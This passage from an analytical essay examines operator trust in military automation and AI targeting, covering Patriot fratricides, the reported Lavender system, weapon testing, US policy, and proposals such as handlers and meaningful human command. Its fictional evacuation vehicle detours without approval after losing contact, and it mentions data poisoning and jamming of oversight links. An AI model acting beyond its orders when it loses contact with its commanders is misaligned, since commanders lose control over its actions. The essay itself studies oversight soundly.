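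The comparison is therefore stronger for doctrine than for results. The Navy gave people more ways to intervene and warned them about IFF, but neither measure protected the *Gettysburg*'s watch team from a fault that their colleagues already knew about. Nobody can use these cases to rank the two systems, because they involve different decades, software and enemies, and there is no public count of the friendly aircraft each system correctly left alone.

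### Crews that prefer to do the work themselves

The Patriot shootdowns made commanders cautious. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission first. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the restriction was never tested.

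Too much supervision can also be fatal. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew takes 10 seconds to consider each shot, it can deal with only six of them. Hawley, who warned against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, still accepts that a crew facing such an attack needs a high level of automation.

Soldiers showed a milder reluctance in US Army trials of armed robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. They worked from a crewed vehicle alongside an uncrewed, armed one during live-fire gunnery and training exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that the teams often reached qualifying scores. Yet crew members reported low to moderate trust, did many tasks by hand, and were slow to adopt the technology despite substantial training.

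This looks like undertrust, but the scores can't prove it because crews earned them partly by doing the work themselves. A qualifying score may reflect the soldiers' skill more than the software's performance. Brewer and colleagues suggest that soldiers may have held back because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to them. If the software was still unreliable, low trust was appropriate. The Army could test this by having the same crews fire some rounds with the automation and some by hand, then comparing the results.

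Training a crew to operate a vehicle also may not teach them how often its automation works, especially if they take over at once. Operators of the simulated armed robot described earlier, however, had instructions to take over only when this would save time, so they kept seeing what it could do.

Crews may also have little reason to hand tasks to automation if a gunnery test rewards hits but not the attention that automation saves. A crew that can aim by hand on a range might struggle to do so while watching for an ambush. Brewer and colleagues found that the better crews spoke more formally and used more words about seeing and hearing. Telling each other what they observed may have helped them shoot well, or skilled crews may just talk that way.

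### A known error rate and a 20-second check

Commanders who plan strikes in advance often have more say over how long each check takes than an air-defence crew does, because the crew can't choose how fast a missile flies.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said staff had checked a sample of several hundred of the system's choices and found about 90% correct, and the army had then approved the system for widespread use. According to them, officers then often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

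The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 90% and 20-second figures come from what the officers told Abraham.

If their account is right, people knew the error rate but checked very little. The checking rule would call for a careful check of every name, because a 10% chance of error with a human life at stake far outweighs the minutes each check takes. The army seems instead to have treated the system's average accuracy as a pass mark, and to have checked less once the system had passed.

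A brief check can also leave the error rate almost unchanged. Suppose 10 names in 100 are wrong, and one of those 10 belongs to a woman. Confirming that each target is a man removes her name and leaves 9 wrong names among 99, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

The officers reportedly knew where some of those mistakes came from. They said the system could mark police and civil-defence workers, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Knowing this is much more useful than knowing the average error rate, but finding out who currently has a phone takes longer than 20 seconds, so an officer with a quota of targets to approve might skip the check despite knowing what to look for.

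An army's own choices can also make an average error rate from a sample outdated. Suppose a system gives each person a score and marks the 1,000 highest, of whom 10% are wrongly marked. If commanders lower the cut-off to get more targets, the next 1,000 people will be less certain cases. If 30% of those are wrong, the error rate for the whole list doubles to 20%. An officer who still relies on the 10% figure, which was correct for the original list, would be overtrusting the system.

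This doesn't establish that the system made more mistakes than analysts would have made without it. That comparison would require the analysts' error rate, measured on the same kinds of people and by the same standard.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

Much less is publicly established about how AI affected particular strikes in the US campaign against Iran in 2026. A deadly strike on a school in Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's growing use of AI in targeting. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

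The warning fits the Patriot cases, in which a crew approved the shot at the Tornado without a good way to check the label. But the warning is general, and it doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school in Minab or that whoever approved the strike relied on one.

A strike on a school can result from different failures. Software might misread an image or accurately copy an outdated database entry, people might choose the target without any AI, or a weapon might miss. Knowing how often the software misreads images would help an approver only with the first of these. To catch the outdated entry, the approver would need to know the date of the information and have time to look for something newer.

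*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. An investigator of the Minab strike would need to learn whether software proposed the target, what the approvers knew about the software's errors, how old its information was, and how long they spent on the decision. Without those answers, the strike can't be counted as evidence for or against any claim about operators' trust in AI.

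### Finding the cause afterwards

Misplaced trust was one of several conditions for the shootdown, and even a detailed inquiry can't easily isolate its effect the way an experiment could. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the aircraft's IFF had worked. They might also have lived if someone had loaded the simpler codes, if the software's criteria had been narrower, or if the Patriot crew had waited. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

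An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to destroy the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. The findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

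Hawley's own account also needs caution. He says that he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that a member of the Army's inquiry later told him it had predicted everything that happened. The version that Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 already mentions the shootdowns, so outsiders can't use it to judge how specific the original warning was. His broader argument has better support, because Patriot crews had similar incidents in later tests of updated software. Those crews had not met their training goals either, so the tests can't separate the effects of software and training.

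Inquiries also begin with failures, but crews with the same training, and presumably much the same trust in Patriot, made the nine successful engagements. To estimate how often that trust caused crews to make mistakes, an investigator would need a record of every track the software labelled as a missile, including those on which a crew rightly held fire or nearly fired by mistake.

This kind of error would still occur without the machine. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded because the location was wrong.

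## How armed forces can give operators competence knowledge

An air-defence crew could work together for two years and never see how their software fails. Suppose it mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and the crew tracks 200 friendly aircraft in that time. The crew would have an 82% chance of never seeing the mistake. Sixty such crews would track 12,000 friendly aircraft and see about 12 mistakes, which might be enough for an analyst to work out what those aircraft had in common. But the crews would have to report every mistake, including the harmless ones, and the analyst would have to send the findings back to them.

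Soldiers also take what they have learned with them when they change jobs, and software updates make old lessons obsolete. If the software changes every six months, the 60 crews will see only about three mistakes with each version.

Combat causes failures that do not appear in peacetime work. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed degraded communications, software errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported. An enemy who finds a way to fool one vehicle can fool every vehicle of the same type, so failures that were rare and scattered in training may all happen on the same day.

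Jamming can also end live supervision. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that a vehicle's dependence on a continuous, high-capacity link gives the enemy a target. An operator who may lose the link has to decide before the vehicle leaves whether it can manage the trip alone, which requires knowing the vehicle's limits. Only the armed force has enough crews, test ranges and records to find those limits.

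### Turning tests into limits

In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system in conditions that resemble combat, but covering enough of those conditions is hard. Three kinds of weather, day or night, and jamming on or off make 12 combinations. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 flawless runs in each combination to show a failure rate below 1%, or about 3,600 runs in all. If they can do only 300 runs in total, each combination gets 25. After 25 flawless runs on a wet night with jamming, the failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 11%.

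Testers can focus on conditions where they expect trouble, but they may guess wrong. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). An image-recognition program could identify a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions, but not when they lay at unusual angles. Buses seldom lie on their sides on ordinary roads, but wrecked vehicles are common on a battlefield. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but testers still can't try scenes nobody has thought of.

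A system that keeps learning in the field is harder to test, because it may no longer behave like the version the testers examined. A force can freeze the software during a deployment, but then the system can't adapt when the enemy changes tactics.

Test results help a crew only when somebody turns them into limits the crew can apply. A crew that knows only that the software is right in 97% of trials can't tell which labels to doubt. Nor can they use a warning about weak radar signals if their screen doesn't show signal strength. A usable limit links a condition the crew can see to an action, such as "When the jamming light is on, do not fire on the software's label alone."

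Crews also need to know whether a limit was set because the system failed beyond it or because nobody tested the system there. A commander with wounded soldiers to move might reasonably send a vehicle over untested ground, but not over ground where it is known to get stuck.

After a software change, only some of a system's old limits still apply. Testers should repeat the cases that the old version failed, along with some that it passed, because fixing one error can cause another elsewhere. Someone then has to tell crews which limits no longer apply.

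Thorough testing takes time. An Air Force spokesperson quoted in GovCIO Media's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy* said the goal is "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision" and not an exhaustive checklist. That can be the right choice, because a unit under drone attack may lose more people waiting for a perfect weapon than it would through the faults of an imperfect one. But crews should treat any condition the service skipped as untested, and they can do so only if someone gives them a list of those conditions.

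The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests and in 2024 issued a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. With fewer people to review tests, more depends on the services and manufacturers, who often have reasons to want a weapon approved.

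### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because a person doesn't have to approve each shot, a commander can also exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to switch the weapon on. To do that well, the commander needs to know the weapon's limits.

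The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, further tests after changes to the system, and training in what the system can and cannot do. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

The 2023 text replaced the one from 2012. A Department of Defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 text apparently remains in force.

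The definition of autonomous weapons is in dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them.

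The directive's rules on testing and training apply to the targeting software an officer uses to approve a strike if that software counts as a weapon. They might not apply if a human formally picks the target, even when that person spends only 20 seconds on the choice, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the draft doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The incident reports could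 help operators more than the general phrase, because they would collect rare failures in one place. But if the reports go only to Congress, crews could be as uninformed as the Patriot crews were in 2003.

### Practising with failures

Military leaders often say that training is meant to build trust. According to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall sees simulations and exercises as key to boosting trust between operators and the uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. But if the simulated jets never fail, the exercises will raise trust whether or not the real jets are reliable.

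Training that reproduces the software's real failure rate may show trainees too few errors to learn from. If software misidentifies one aircraft in 1,000, a trainee who handles 50 simulated aircraft has about a 5% chance of seeing an error. An instructor can plant ten errors among the 50 so that the trainee learns to recognise them, but the trainee may then expect the real software to be wrong a fifth of the time. The instructor therefore has to teach the true error rate separately.

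Operators' general experience with AI is a poor substitute for such practice. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge.

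A short introductory course might move soldiers from caution to overtrust, but the study can't establish this. It compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, and its participants were members of the public who faced no danger.

A later study, *Looks Fine to Me*, found that experience with AI agents did not detectably help programmers find hidden defects, which gives little reason to expect that experience alone will solve the problem.

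Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the robots than in teams where the robots gave direction. This preference could help a force plan its teams, but it doesn't show whether the cadets could tell a good robot from a bad one.

### Soldiers as handlers

Directive 3000.09 requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of AI but, as Wood observes, doesn't explore how they should acquire it. Wood argues that soldiers should become handlers of AI systems, much as some soldiers handle assault dogs. A handler can't follow a dog's reasoning but can learn what the dog does well, what upsets it and when to keep it on the leash.

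Wood considers two other comparisons. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but that brings in the wrongs of using children in war and suggests more unpredictability than an army should accept. Others compare a human-machine team to a centaur, half human and half horse. Wood thinks this has helped people design better teams but hides the machine's ability to act when nobody is directing it.

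Handlers would start work while developers are still training the system. They would learn what data it trains on, watch its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to use the system. The handler would still judge whether using it was lawful in the circumstances, and would halt a strike that put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

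Having handlers try to break the system is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it teaches them to recognise the limits of the system's competence. Someone who has spent a week driving the supply robot into tall grass will know what the video looks like just before the robot stops, which they couldn't learn from a manual that gives only the failure rate.

Wood also expects handlers to develop reliable gut feelings, as tank commanders do when they sense that something is wrong with their vehicle. This claim is more doubtful. Wood concedes that even pet owners don't always predict their own animals' behaviour well, and that handlers would also need some technical knowledge. Intuitions about AI can mislead, as Vafa and colleagues found with language models. Intuitions also need feedback to improve, and handlers would get almost none about failures that rarely happen.

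The comparison with dogs has limits that Wood acknowledges:

- A network can spread one AI system's mistake across many vehicles, while a dog's mistake involves only that dog.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy. AI systems make them because of programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or electronic attack, so handlers must look for different warning signs.
- A dog's mistake usually belongs to a particular situation, but a machine's may point to a larger fault.
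- Dogs can show sincerity towards their handlers, and it is unclear how an AI system could.

Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armies use such robots partly to spare soldiers these risks. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a particular AI program and loading it into a vehicle shortly before deployment, so that the handler keeps the same program if the vehicle is lost.

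Software updates make this pairing difficult. A dog's temperament rarely changes suddenly, but an update can change an AI program's behavior overnight, and a handler with a year's experience of the old version may be confidently wrong about the new one. Handlers would need time to look for ways to make each major update fail. If a force had 500 drones running the same program, a few handlers could do this and write down what they found, but most operators would then rely on a manual rather than their own experience.

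Wood would hold handlers responsible for what their systems do, which is fair only if they had a reasonable chance to foresee a failure. If testers knew about a fault and never reported it to the handler, as happened with Patriot, blaming the handler would protect the people who withheld that information. Wood leaves the details of the proposal to further work with soldiers and policymakers. To test the proposal, an experiment could compare handlers who took part in a system's training with operators who received only the finished system and its stated limits.

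### Orders instead of continuous supervision

A commander can also make more of the decisions before the machine leaves. Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They borrow from mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. The philosopher Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposing that commanders set out in advance what a weapon may do, much as patients write instructions for their future medical care.

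Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy missiles make a helicopter too risky, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. One is fast but exposed, another runs partly under trees, and the last is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure rises above normal, and to send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the travel time.

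On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3% to the trip. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as an example of disciplined initiative because it served the purpose of the order. On a 40-minute drive, the vehicle would have exceeded the 5% threshold by less than a minute, so few commanders would object. But if the detour had added 40% to the drive, or passed close to enemy troops, the soldier could have died. The order didn't cover what the vehicle should do without contact. A safer order would add a separate limit, such as "If you can't reach me, accept a delay of up to 10%. Beyond that, wait under cover and keep calling." The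 commander would also need evidence from tests that the vehicle obeys such an order when its radio fails.

The commander in the story relies on the vehicle's own estimates of travel time, detection, energy use and breakdown for each route, which are only as good as its self-assessment. Somebody also trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for this kind of mission months earlier, but the track is unusually dry. If the testers worked only on damp ground, their certificate might not cover dusty conditions, and the commander needs to know that before choosing a route.

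In 2020, the analyst Bunker judged that machines could only partly meet most of the main principles of mission command, and could not meet mutual trust at all. Hepworth and colleagues agree about mutual trust, since a vehicle can't trust its commander, but they upgrade shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative from "yes and no" to "yes". They base this on recent advances in AI, a review of research and the evacuation story, which can show that their idea is coherent but not that a real vehicle would interpret the order correctly.

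The Australian Defence Force's 2024 command doctrine ties trust to competence at the assigned task, according to Hepworth and colleagues. By that standard, a year of carrying ammunition reliably is not enough reason to trust a vehicle to carry casualties.

Hepworth and colleagues write that by 2025 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons had changed its wording from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording allows different arrangements for missile defence and drone strikes, but governments still have to agree on what each context requires.

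### Certifying weapons or checking each strike

Cummings goes further, arguing that a last-second human check is often a poor safeguard. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process had missed the error. The weapon hit the coordinates it was given, and the pilot had little chance of noticing the mistake from the cockpit.

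In 1994, American F-15 pilots checked their targets over northern Iraq but still mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones. The pilots shot down both, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the F-15s from the same aircraft did not know this.

Cummings therefore wants a senior decision-maker to certify beforehand that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers and the military would also certify, through rigorous tests, that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people could in similar circumstances. In 2019 she thought Tomahawk cruise missiles already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that attacks on moving or unexpected targets still needed human control because image recognition was too unreliable. She also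 wanted to end US weapon makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Armed forces need to compare a weapon's error rate with people's separately for each set of conditions. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target 0.2% of the time in clear air and 8% of the time in dust, while people err 3% and 4% of the time. If a tenth of the trials take place in dust, the weapon averages about 1% and people about 3%, so the weapon is certified as more accurate. In a desert campaign where half the targets are in dust, the weapon's error rate rises to 4.1% and people's only to 3.5%. A commander who relied on the certificate there would choose the worse option, even though the certificate was accurate for the trials.

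Supporters of human judgment at the point of force can reply that certifiers never see the scene. A bus may have parked beside the target since they approved it, or the soldiers inside may be trying to surrender. Someone with a live view might notice and stop the strike. Advocates of meaningful human control also ask for other safeguards. According to Hepworth and colleagues, definitions of the idea commonly include operator training, enough time to intervene, extensive testing and clear accountability.

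Whether the check helps depends on how well people do it and how much harm a mistaken refusal causes. Suppose a certified weapon chooses wrongly in 20 of 1,000 engagements. A person who watches each engagement stops 10 of the wrong ones but also stops 49 (5%) of the 980 correct ones. If the targets are buildings, the 49 refusals may cause only delays, and preventing 10 wrongful strikes easily justifies those delays. If the targets are incoming missiles, up to 49 of them could get through.

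Another argument is moral, and test results cannot settle it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions in the defence bill, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Someone who holds this view could accept that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than people and still object to letting it decide whom to kill.

Each arrangement depends on a different person having the right knowledge.

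| Arrangement | What someone must know | Who must know it |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers | What makes this particular system fail, and the signs that it is about to | The soldier who works with it |
| Meaningful human command | The tested limits, and what the machine does when it reaches them or loses contact | The commander who gives the order |
| Certification | How the weapon compares with people in each set of conditions, and whether the target information is correct and current | Testers and the official who approves the target |
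| Judgment at the point of force | What a wrong target looks like, and what has changed at the scene | The person who can stop the strike |

A force can combine these arrangements. Testers could certify a drone for use against armoured vehicles in open country, a commander could confine it to one valley for an hour, and an operator could keep the power to call it off as long as the link lasts. But the operator's veto shouldn't count as a safeguard where the enemy is likely to jam the link.

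### The Air Force and AI agents in 2026

The US Air Force is trying to introduce AI widely while its people are still learning what to trust. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for moving from "deliberate experimentation" to using AI throughout the service. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, September 2026) reported that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions before they were comfortable with AI agents. The permissions matter most for supervision because they determine what an agent may do without human approval.

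At an Air Force conference that month, Michael Hiatt, an executive at the weapons company Epirus, argued that trust is crucial when a crew has only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'* that Hiatt wants people to approve actions at first, and eventually to start the process and then stay out of it. In his example, an officer who knows that a directed-energy weapon will stop the drones can save scarce interceptor missiles for other threats. Hiatt has a product to sell, but the example is a good one. General trust isn't enough for that choice, because the officer needs to know which drones the weapon stops, at what range and in what weather.

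Luke Cropsey, the general in charge of the Air Force's battle-network programmes, describes a more cautious approach in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He recommends starting with narrow uses, where operators still have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. Operators become less able to do this as agents take on broader work. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Cropsey also describes "high trust human machine teams" as the goal. High trust is a good goal only when the machines are competent enough to justify it, and a service that measures its progress by how much its people trust AI could mistake overtrust for success.

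Different parts of the Pentagon may also want trust to serve different purposes. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, if lawyers and compliance officers define trust, they will favour explanations and human approval, which are more likely to provide someone to blame than to help win wars. The Tornado shootdown partly supports this worry, but it also shows why someone outside the combat units should insist on evidence, because crews drilled to trust the system had no reason to ask for it.

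Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo reported on 2 December set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could collect failure reports from every unit that uses the same software and send out revised limits after each update. It would also have an interest in making autonomous weapons look successful, which is a reason for another organization to do the testing.
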